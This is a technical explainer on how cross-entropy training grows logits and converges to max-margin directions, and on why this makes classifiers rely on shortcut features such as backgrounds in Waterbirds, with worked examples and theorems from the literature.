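# Cross-entropy, margin maximization and growing logits on shortcut features

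## Logits, margins and shortcut features

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural-network classifiers learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct classes little probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss through many small changes to the model's weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the model can classify every training example correctly, this process has no natural stopping point, because the loss can always fall a little further as the model's raw scores grow and its probabilities approach certainty.

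Training data also tend to contain shortcuts. In photographs of birds, the background often indicates the kind of bird, because ducks, for example, are mostly photographed on water. A model that relies on the background gets the exceptions wrong, and if its raw scores are large, it assigns the wrong answer a probability near 1. Researchers have offered several explanations of why this happens. It is unclear whether limiting the size of the scores would stop a model from using the shortcut or only make its mistakes look less certain.

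### From scores to probabilities

For an input $x$, a classifier with $k$ classes computes $k$ raw scores $f_1, \ldots, f_k$. These are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{f_j}}{e^{f_1} + \cdots + e^{f_k}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest logit. If $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss on that example is $-\log p_y$, and training lowers its average over the training set. The loss is 0.69 when the correct class has probability 0.5 and 0.01 when it has probability 0.99. A loss of zero would require a probability of 1, which softmax never produces from finite logits.

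With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters. Most of the theory therefore uses this difference as a single score $f(x)$, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, so a positive score predicts $+1$. The margin of an example is the label times the score, $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The right label gets probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and cross-entropy becomes the binary logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

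| Margin | Probability of the right label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

The top row is a confident error, since the wrong label has probability 0.993. In the bottom rows the probabilities barely change, and margins of 10 and 15 both give 1.000 to three decimals. This is saturation, where softmax gives one class a probability so close to 1 that differences between inputs barely affect it. The slope of the loss also shrinks, because its size equals the probability of the wrong label. Per unit of margin, an example at margin 10 has about 1/6,000 as much influence on the next weight update as an example at margin 1.

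### Core features and shortcut features

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset for training models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assembled it from two existing image collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) appear in front of an ocean or a lake and 5% in front of a forest. The proportions are reversed for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has enough exceptions to measure how well a model handles them.

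The bird is the core feature here, the feature that determines the label. The background is a shortcut feature: it predicts the label in most training examples but does not determine it. The majority group consists of the examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and the minority group of those in which it disagrees. (Much of the literature says "spurious" for shortcut, and "stable" or "signal" for core.)

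CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, contains a naturally occurring shortcut. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, less than 1%, so treating a man's face as evidence of dark hair adds very little to a model's training loss.

For both datasets, researchers divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, until it fitted the training data. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. Random guessing between the two labels would get 50%.

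Yet the same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so they had fitted the exceptions, but in a way that did not carry over to new images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the same pattern in models large enough to fit all the training data. Test error was highest on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though training error on those groups was zero. They informally describe this as "memorizing" the minority examples.

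Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the core features, the bird's body and the hair colour, determine the label in these two tasks. A model could therefore drive the loss to zero without using the shortcut, so it is puzzling that models rely on it. The claim about labels is slightly idealized for Waterbirds, which has some labelling mistakes; *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original and a corrected copy. But a handful of wrong labels would hardly explain a gap of 37 percentage points between average and worst-group accuracy.

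### Direction and scale

Training data are separable if some setting of the model classifies all of them correctly. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the input features, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. For such a model, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) defines the data as separable if some weight vector $w$ gives every training example a positive margin. If one such vector exists, there are usually many, pointing in different directions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) observes that some of these directions generalize well and others do not.

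Zero training error does not determine which solution a training algorithm will reach. The algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some zero-error solutions rather than others, even though the loss does not explicitly favor them. The max-margin direction, which will be important later, is the direction of the weight vector that makes the smallest training margin as large as possible for a given vector length.

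Any weight vector splits into its length and a unit vector, $w = \|w\|\,u$, and the margin splits with it:

$$y f(x) = \|w\| \cdot \left( y\, u \cdot x \right)$$

The length is positive, so the sign of the margin, and therefore which inputs the model misclassifies, depends only on the direction $u$. The length affects how confident the model's predictions look, whether they are right or wrong.

The relative sizes of a linear model's weights determine which examples it gets wrong, while their overall scale affects only its confidence. For example, a model might see only two features, each equal to +1 or −1. The core feature always equals the label, while the shortcut equals the label in the majority group and its opposite in the minority group. If the core feature has weight 1 and the shortcut has weight 2, majority examples have margin 1 + 2 = 3 and minority examples have margin 1 − 2 = −1.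 The model gets every minority example wrong and gives the wrong label probability 0.73. Multiplying both weights by 5 makes the minority margin −5, so the model makes the same errors but gives the wrong label probability 0.993. Multiplying the original weights by 10 raises that probability to 0.99995. If the weights are instead 2 for the core feature and 1 for the shortcut, the minority margin is +1 and the model is right at every scale.

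Unlike the toy model with weights 1 and 2, real models can fit the minority examples in their training sets, because they have many other inputs they can use to memorize a few exceptions. The toy model's arithmetic is still a reasonable description of what happens on new minority examples, because the memorized details don't help there.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, make a similar split for several classes, but they apply it to the logits instead of the weights. The vector of logits for one input is its Euclidean length, the logit norm, times a unit vector. They prove that multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 leaves the predicted class unchanged and never lowers its probability. The reason is easy to see once the probability of the predicted class $c$ is in the form

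$$p_c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-(f_c - f_j)}}$$

Since $c$ has the largest logit, no gap $f_c - f_j$ is negative. Multiplying the logits by a factor greater than 1 widens every positive gap and shrinks the corresponding exponential $e^{-(f_c - f_j)}$, so $p_c$ rises, or stays the same if every gap is zero.

In a linear model, the length of the weight vector scales the scores of all inputs equally, while the logit norm varies from input to input. Dividing all logits by the same constant greater than 1 lowers confidence on every input, but dividing each input's logits by their own norm can lower confidence much more on some inputs than on others.

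### Calibration and ranking

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Confidence can be good in two largely independent ways.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure and several others.

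The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means that some confidence threshold separates all the correct answers from all the errors, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

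A rule that uses only the background and reports 95% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated on images with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, because it is right on 95% of them. But it calls every waterbird on land a landbird, and its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A classifier can also have terrible calibration and an AUROC of 1, for example if it is right half the time, with 99% confidence when right and 98% when wrong.

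Rescaling can fix calibration but does much less to improve ranking. Sarfati and colleagues note that the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any adjustment that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) concludes that calibration can be fixed after training, but that no order-preserving correction can help a model separate cases it could not already separate. In a binary task, dividing all scores by a common constant preserves the order. With three or more classes, it can reorder some inputs, because confidence then depends on several gaps between logits.

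Confident errors matter in practice because a system that refers only its low-confidence predictions to a human will not refer them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that abstain below a confidence threshold so that a human expert can take over. On all five datasets they used, each with known shortcuts, average accuracy on the remaining predictions improved as the classifier abstained more. In CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell, because the model's more confident predictions within that group were more likely to be wrong. In Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

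One of the five datasets consists of chest x-rays, and the task is to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the very patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

### Three accounts of the cause

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut reliance to margin maximization, the implicit bias of gradient descent on cross-entropy towards the max-margin direction. When the shortcut is a strong input and few training examples contradict it, using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions can achieve the required margins with smaller weights than relying mainly on the core feature.

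In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study the early part of training in a small network. In this network, the shortcut grows exponentially at the start, and the large margins it produces on the majority group then slow learning and keep the core feature suppressed.

Wei and colleagues study overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs rather than shortcuts specifically, and they point to large logits as a cause. Increasing the logit norm still lowers the cross-entropy loss on examples the model already classifies correctly, so their method, LogitNorm, trains on logits divided by their norm and by a fixed temperature.

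## Why cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the logits

Wei and colleagues point out that larger logits lower the loss on examples a model already gets right. This is part of a more general result, which the other two accounts also accept and which Soudry and colleagues proved for linear models. On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weight vector grow without limit, and its direction converges to the max-margin direction. The growth requires only separable data and a loss that keeps falling as margins rise. The direction also depends on how fast the loss flattens out at large margins and on the training algorithm.

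### No finite minimum

If a weight vector $w$ classifies every training example correctly, all the margins are positive, so doubling $w$ doubles them and lowers the loss on every example. No separating vector can therefore be a minimum. A vector that misclassifies an example can't be one either, because its loss on that example is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while a long enough separating vector brings the total loss arbitrarily close to zero.

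This leaves open whether gradient descent might stall somewhere along the way. To rule that out, Soudry and colleagues take any separating vector $w_*$ and compute its dot product with the gradient of the total loss $L$:

$$w_* \cdot \nabla L(w) = \sum_n \ell'(m_n)\,\left(y_n\, w_* \cdot x_n\right)$$

Here $m_n$ is the margin of training example $n$ under the current weights, and $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss. The slope is negative at every margin, and the factor in brackets is positive because $w_*$ separates the data, so the sum is negative and the gradient cannot be zero at any finite $w$. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient toward zero. This can happen here only if every slope $\ell'(m_n)$ shrinks to zero, which requires every training margin to grow to infinity. The loss then goes to zero and the length of $w$ to infinity.

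The argument can fail if the training set is not separable. If the same input appears four times in the training set, three times with label $+1$ and once with label $-1$, the loss on those examples is lowest when the predicted probability of $+1$ is 0.75. That corresponds to a score of $\log 3$, about 1.1, and any larger score raises the loss. However, large networks often fit their whole training set, and the Waterbirds and CelebA networks very nearly did.

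A training set with a single example shows how fast the growth is. Soudry and colleagues use the input $x = (1, 0)$ with label $+1$ and the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which is almost identical to the logistic loss at large margins. They also make the steps so small that training becomes continuous in time. The margin is then simply the first weight, $w_1$, which grows at the rate $e^{-w_1}$, so it slows down as it gets larger. Starting from zero, the solution is

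$$w_1(t) = \log(t + 1)$$

and the loss is $1/(t+1)$. The second weight never changes, because the input is zero there. If it starts at 1, the weight vector is initially at a right angle to the max-margin direction, which is $(1, 0)$, and turns toward it only because $w_1$ grows.

| Training time | Margin | Loss | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 12.2° |
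| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 8.2° |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 4.1° |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 27.6 | 0.000000000001 | 2.1° |

The margin grows as $\log t$, so it reaches 6.9 after a thousand units of time, 13.8 after a million and 27.6 after a trillion. Since $2\log t = \log t^2$, doubling the logits requires squaring the time.

### The direction of growth

For a training set of any size, the theorem gives the weights after $t$ steps as

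$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ is a residual and $\hat{w}$ is the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n\, w \cdot x_n \geq 1 \text{ for every } n$$

This is the problem that a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) solves. It finds the shortest weight vector $w$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, which is equivalent to maximizing the smallest margin at a fixed length. If the smallest margin is exactly 1, then the smallest margin per unit of length is $1/\|w\|$, which is largest when $w$ is shortest.

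The residual stays bounded for almost all datasets. For the exceptions, which have probability zero if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, it grows no faster than $\log\log t$. In either case, the first term eventually dwarfs the residual, so $w(t)$ converges in direction to $\hat{w}$.

Soudry and colleagues checked this on a synthetic problem whose maximum-margin solution is $\hat{w} = (0.5, 0.5)$. The two closest examples of the positive class are at $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$, their mirror images belong to the negative class, and 12 other points lie farther from the boundary. Each of the four closest examples has a margin of exactly 1 under $\hat{w}$. During training, the length of the weight vector grew logarithmically and the loss fell as $1/t$, while the angle between the weight vector and $\hat{w}$ shrank very slowly.

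The theorem has three assumptions. The first is that the data are separable, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. The second is that the loss is smooth and positive and falls strictly toward zero as the margin grows. Every example therefore keeps contributing to the gradient, however well the model already classifies it, and the smoothness keeps gradient descent from overshooting as long as the step size is below a bound that depends on the data. These two assumptions are enough to make the logits grow without limit. The third is that the slope of the loss shrinks like $e^{-m}$ at large margins $m$. The logistic loss satisfies this, because the size of its slope is $1/(1+e^{m})$. With this exponential tail, gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction among all the directions that separate the data.

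The starting weights and the step size can affect the residual but not the limiting direction. In least-squares regression with more weights than examples, by contrast, gradient descent converges to a finite solution that depends on the starting weights. The theorem applies to linear models trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size for each weight, converged to a different separator in one of the paper's simulations.

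### Why the closest examples determine the direction

With the exponential loss, each update adds up the training inputs, signed by their labels, with weights that depend on their margins:

$$-\nabla L(w) = \sum_n e^{-m_n}\, y_n x_n$$

Suppose the direction of $w$ has settled and only its length is still growing, by a factor $g$. Two examples with margins 1 and 1.5 at $g = 1$ then have margins $g$ and $1.5g$, so the influence of the second example relative to the first is $e^{-0.5g}$. That is 37% at $g = 2$, 0.7% at $g = 10$ and 0.005% at $g = 20$. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margin, called the support vectors, noticeably affect the updates.

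Since the weight vector becomes infinitely long, its starting value and the early updates no longer matter, and its direction must come from the late updates, which are sums of support vectors. Scaled so that the smallest margin is 1, the limit therefore has the form

$$\hat{w} = \sum_n \alpha_n\, y_n x_n$$

where no coefficient $\alpha_n$ is negative, and $\alpha_n$ is zero for every example with a margin above 1. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for the SVM problem, and a vector that meets them, with all margins at least 1, must be its solution. In the synthetic problem, for instance, $(0.5, 0.5)$ is a quarter of the sum of $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$.

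So far the argument assumes that the direction settles. To prove that it does, Soudry and colleagues substitute the predicted path $\hat{w}\log t$ into the updates and bound the deviation from it. On this path, each support vector has a margin of $\log t$ plus a constant, so its weight in the update is proportional to $1/t$, which matches the rate at which $\hat{w}\log t$ grows. If a support vector's margin is larger than the path predicts, its weight in the update falls, and if the margin is smaller, its weight rises, so deviations correct themselves. An example farther from the boundary has a margin of about $\theta \log t$ with $\theta > 1$, so its weight is about $t^{-\theta}$. The sum of these weights stays finite however long training runs, so the farther examples can shift the model's parameters only by a limited amount and cannot change the limiting direction.

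The number of examples of each kind has no direct effect on $\hat{w}$, because a thousand copies of one image impose the same constraint on the SVM problem as a single copy. The 95% majority in Waterbirds affects the limit only because it leaves few distinct exceptions for the model to fit.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that gradient descent can reach the max-margin direction even without an exactly exponential tail. It does so for a large family of losses whose slope shrinks faster than any power of the margin, provided the direction converges at all. With polynomial tails, it may settle on a different direction. If the slope shrank as $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the margin, an example with 1.5 times the smallest margin would always keep 44% of the closest example's influence, so the farther examples would continue to affect the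 direction.

The hinge loss, the usual loss for training SVMs, is exactly zero once the margin passes a threshold. According to Nacson and colleagues, gradient descent on it without a penalty on the weights typically stops at a finite point that depends on the initialization. *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting* (2013) points out that in boosting, too, minimizing the hinge loss can end at any solution with zero error, including one with poor margins.

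### Forerunners

Researchers connected margins with boosting, which builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time, well before the theorem on gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues trace this work to Schapire and colleagues in 1998. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, amounts to lowering the exponential loss by changing one weight at a time.

*Boosting with early stopping* (2005) proves that, on linearly separable problems, AdaBoost with vanishingly small steps maximizes the $L^1$ margin if run to convergence. The $L^1$ margin is the smallest margin on the training data divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Gradient descent instead maximizes the smallest margin divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, which can favor a different separator. Limiting the sum of absolute weights tends to concentrate weight on a few features, while limiting Euclidean length tends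 to spread it over many. The max-margin direction therefore depends partly on the algorithm, even with the same data and loss.

According to Soudry and colleagues, Rosset and colleagues studied explicit regularization in 2004 by adding a penalty on the size of the weights to a logistic-type loss and tracking the minimum as the penalty's strength shrank toward zero. The minimizing weights grow without bound as the penalty vanishes, and their direction converges to the max-margin direction for the norm used in the penalty. With a penalty of fixed strength, the minimizing weights are finite and generally not a max-margin solution.

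*Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* describes a link between the two lines of work, using an example in which 7,000 boosting steps of size 0.003 traced the same path as the exact solutions under a gradually weaker $L^1$ penalty. The general equivalence was then a conjecture. None of this earlier work covered ordinary gradient descent without a penalty, the case Soudry and colleagues settled.

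### Several classes

With $k$ classes, a linear model has one weight vector per class, and the logit for class $j$ is $w_j \cdot x$. For almost all separable datasets and small enough steps, gradient descent on cross-entropy gives

$$w_j(t) = \hat{w}_j \log t + \rho_j(t)$$

with bounded residuals. The vectors $\hat{w}_1, \ldots, \hat{w}_k$ minimize the sum of the squared lengths, under the constraint that the correct logit of every training example exceeds each of its other logits by at least 1. The gap between two logits plays the part that the margin plays with two classes.

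On every training example, the gaps between the correct logit and the others grow at least as fast as $\log t$, up to a constant. A gap between two logits is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the logit norm, so the logit norm also grows without limit. Wei and colleagues use LogitNorm to hold fixed the norm that cross-entropy would otherwise keep increasing throughout training, at least in the linear case.

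### How slowly the direction converges

The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance between the normalized weight vector and the normalized max-margin vector shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$ for almost all datasets. The gap between the smallest margin and the best achievable one also shrinks as $1/\log t$. The training loss can therefore be tiny while the direction is still some way from its limit. In the single-example table, the loss was $10^{-6}$ at an angle of 4.1°. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* states that getting within a distance $\gamma$ of the max-margin direction takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\gamma$.

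The same survey describes a result by Shamir that, much earlier in training, gradient descent already achieves a large enough margin on enough of the training set to protect against overfitting. This is less reassuring when the examples of interest are a small minority, because a large share of the data can have good margins even if those examples do not.

Nacson and colleagues showed that the shrinking gradient causes the slow rate. With a fixed step size, none of the loss tails they analyzed gives a better rate than the exponential. But if the step size grows in inverse proportion to the gradient, the shortfall in the margin under the exponential loss shrinks as $\log t / \sqrt{t}$. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after a million steps is then 0.014 instead of the 0.072 for a fixed step size.

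### What growth does to errors

The theorem also determines what happens on new inputs, because the score of any input is $w(t) \cdot x$. Take an input with label $y$ that $\hat{w}$ gets wrong, so that $y\,\hat{w}\cdot x = -m$ for some positive $m$. After $t$ steps its margin is $-m\log t + y\,\rho(t)\cdot x$. Putting this into the formula for the probability of the wrong label gives

$$p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1 + C\,t^{-m}}, \qquad C = e^{\,y\,\rho(t)\cdot x}$$

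$C$ can change during training, but it stays between two positive constants if the residual is bounded. Since $t^{-m}$ goes to zero, the probability of the wrong label goes to 1.

The number $m$ is the input's distance from the boundary on the wrong side, divided by the distance of the closest training examples on the right side. At $m = 1$, the model ends up about as confident in the wrong label for this input as it is in the right label for those training examples. The table gives the probability of the wrong label when $C = 1$.

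| $m$ | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

Errors closer to the boundary take much longer to become confident. With $C = 1$, the wrong-label probability reaches 0.99 after 99 steps for an input at $m = 1$, about 9,800 steps at $m = 0.5$ and about 96 million at $m = 0.25$. A different step size or $C$ would change these counts, but errors close to the boundary can stay uncertain throughout any realistic training run.

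Correct predictions approach certainty in the same way. Once the direction of the weights has nearly settled, further growth mostly rescales the logits, so in a binary task it harms calibration much more than AUROC.

This derivation holds whether or not the data contain a shortcut. Examples that contradict a shortcut become confident errors only if $\hat{w}$ misclassifies them, which it does not always do. In the earlier two-feature example, if the training set contains both majority and minority examples, the shortest vector that gives them all a margin of at least 1 is $(1, 0)$, where the first entry is the core weight. This vector gives the shortcut zero weight, however rare the minority examples are.

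Suppose instead that the training set contains only majority examples and that the shortcut feature is larger, with values of $+2$ and $-2$. Then $\hat{w} = (0.2, 0.4)$. A new minority example has a margin of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, and with $C = 1$ the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.996 after 10,000 steps. Real datasets tend to fall between these two cases, and Puli and colleagues address which separator has the maximum margin in that situation.

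The loss on a misclassified input also grows. It is at least as large as the negative of the margin, which is $m\log t$ plus a bounded term. So if $\hat{w}$ misclassifies even one validation example, the total validation loss grows at least in proportion to $\log t$, which Soudry and colleagues state as a corollary of their theorem. Over the population, the expected loss is roughly $\log t$ times the average depth of the errors, counting correct predictions as zero. The error rate can fall at the same time, as the direction improves.

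Soudry and colleagues attribute a rising validation loss to the growing norm of the weights rather than to a worsening model, and they recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training. This is good advice if only the predicted class matters. If people rely on the probabilities, for example to decide which cases a human should check, the model can be getting worse. The advice is also riskier when there is a shortcut, because the average validation error mostly reflects the majority group. That error can keep falling while the model becomes more confident in its errors on a small group.

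### An illustration from CIFAR-10

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples, with momentum, a constant learning rate and no explicit regularization. The experiment shows the pattern over an unusually long run, though it is old and the network is weak by current standards. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the norm is that of the last layer's weights.

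| Epoch | Last-layer norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm doubled and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. After epoch 400, the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points, but the validation loss rose by 0.41.

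The fit with the theory is rough. Under logarithmic growth, each doubling of the training time should add the same amount to the norm. The increase averaged about 2.2 per doubling, but ranged from 0.7 between epochs 200 and 400 to 3.1 between epochs 100 and 200. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, a tenfold increase in training time, the training loss fell by a factor of about 67, which is faster than $1/t$. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because all the layers were changing at once. The logits could therefore grow faster than the norm of the last layer.

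The validation figures also indicate roughly how confident the errors became. If the misclassified images accounted for all of the validation loss, their average loss would be 0.52/0.124, or about 4.2, at epoch 50 and 1.18/0.089, or about 13.3, at epoch 4,000. These are upper limits, because correctly classified images also contribute some loss. A loss of 4.2 corresponds to a probability of 1.5% for the correct class, and a loss of 13.3 to about two in a million.

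## The case that margin maximization favours the shortcut

In the earlier two-feature example, the max-margin solution did not use the shortcut once the training set contained minority examples. Puli and colleagues argue that this changes when a model can memorize those examples, because using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions can then require less weight than using the core feature.

The max-margin separator is the shortest weight vector with all training margins at least 1, so it favours features on which a small weight produces a large score. A feature with values +10 and −10 needs a weight of 0.1 to produce a margin of 1, which adds 0.01 to the squared length of the weight vector. A feature with values +1 and −1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1.

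### A worked example

In an invented dataset, the shortcut feature is +10 or −10 and the core feature is +1 or −1. The core feature's sign always matches the label, while the shortcut's sign matches the label only in the majority group. If the shortcut has weight $w_s$ and the core feature has weight $w_c$, the shortcut contributes $a = 10w_s$ to the margin of a majority example and $-a$ to the margin of a minority example. The core feature contributes $w_c$ to both.

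If the training set has no minority examples, the only constraint is $10w_s + w_c \geq 1$, and the shortest solution is $w = (10, 1)/101$. The shortcut supplies 100/101, or 99%, of the margin. A test input whose shortcut conflicts with its label has a margin of $-100/101 + 1/101 = -0.98$.

Minority examples add the constraint $-10w_s + w_c \geq 1$. Adding the two constraints gives $w_c \geq 1$, so the shortest solution is $w = (0, 1)$, with length 1. As in the earlier example, the model now uses the core feature alone, even though the shortcut is ten times as large.

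Real inputs also contain many details that are unrelated to the label and differ between examples. Suppose there are $k = 10$ minority examples, each with its own noise vector of squared length 300, at right angles to the others. The model can use a simple form of memorization, raising one minority example's margin by $r$ with a weight along its noise vector. This adds $r^2/300$ to the squared length of the weights and leaves the other examples' margins unchanged. For simplicity, the majority examples have no noise.

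The shortest separator gives majority examples a margin of exactly 1, so $w_c = 1 - a$. The two features then give a minority example a margin of $1 - 2a$, and memorization has to supply the missing $2a$. With $B = 10$ for the size of the shortcut, the squared length is

$$\|w\|^2 = \frac{a^2}{B^2} + (1-a)^2 + \frac{k\,(2a)^2}{300}$$

and it is smallest at

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + 1/B^2 + 4k/300} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.01 + 0.133} = 0.875$$

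On majority examples, the shortcut contributes 0.875 of the margin and the core feature contributes 0.125. The weight vector's squared length is 0.125, of which 0.102 comes from memorization. Its length is therefore 0.354, compared with 1 for the core-only separator, so its smallest margin per unit of length is 2.8 times as large.

On a new minority input, the memorized noise directions don't help, so the margin is $0.125 - 0.875 = -0.75$. If the logits grow as $\log t$, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.97 at $t = 100$ and 0.999 at $t = 10{,}000$. The minority examples in the training set have a margin of +1 before this scaling, so the model also becomes confident in their right labels.

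### The theorem

Puli and colleagues prove a similar result for random data. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a shortcut sign $z$ matches it with probability $\rho$. The input is

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

where $\delta$ consists of $d - 2$ independent standard normal numbers. The core feature is the label itself, so the data are always separable. The squared length of $\delta$ is about $d$, which takes the place of 300 in the worked example, and this time all examples have noise.

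Let $w_z$ and $w_y$ be the max-margin weights on the shortcut and the core feature, for $n$ training examples of which $k$ are in the minority group. The theorem states that there are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that $B w_z > w_y$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, provided that $n > N_0$ and

$$0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \geq C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

The exceptions must be few, the noise must have enough dimensions for the model to memorize them, and the shortcut must be large compared with the core feature.

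The proof compares the shortest separators of two kinds. For the kind that relies more on the shortcut, it constructs a separator that gives the core feature zero weight. The shortcut weight contributes about 1 to majority margins, and the noise weights are about $2/d$ times the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, signed by their labels. A minority example's own noise vector is part of this sum, so its dot product with the sum is about $d$, and its margin rises by about 2. A majority example's noise is unrelated to the sum, so the dot product is only of order $\sqrt{kd}$. The separator can therefore fit the minority group while barely changing majority margins. Its squared length is about $1/B^2 + 4k/d$.

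For separators that rely at least as much on the core feature, the proof needs a lower limit on the length. Puli and colleagues derive it from the dual of the optimization problem, but averaging some of the constraints gives essentially the same bound. Take all $k$ minority examples and $9k$ majority examples. Each has a margin of at least 1, so their average margin is also at least 1. The shortcut contributions partly cancel, which leaves a factor of 0.8, and $\bar\delta$ denotes the average of the noise vectors signed by their labels. Since $Bw_z \leq w_y$ for these separators,

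$$1 \;\leq\; 0.8\,Bw_z + w_y + w_e \cdot \bar\delta \;\leq\; 1.8\,w_y + w_e\cdot\bar\delta$$

where $w_e$ is the vector of noise weights. The squared length of $\bar\delta$ is about $d/(10k)$, because averaging shrinks independent noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\|w\|^2$ is then at least about $1/(3.24 + d/(10k))$. If $d/k$ is large, this is close to $10k/d$, more than the $4k/d$ that memorizing the minority costs. With the worked example's values of $B$, $k$ and 300 for $d$, and ignoring random fluctuations, the shortcut separator has a squared length of 0.143 and its rivals at least 0.160.

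A new minority example has an average margin of $w_y - Bw_z$, which is negative, and noise is as likely to lower the margin as to raise it, so accuracy on the minority group is at most 50%. Minority examples in the training set have margins of at least 1, so noise must contribute more to their margins than the two real features combined.

A corollary covers models with fewer weights than training examples. The theorem only requires enough dimensions to memorize the minority group, so $d$ can be smaller than $n$ if that group is small enough. In that case, the result doesn't require overparameterization (more parameters than the model needs to fit the data), which researchers often blame for shortcut learning.

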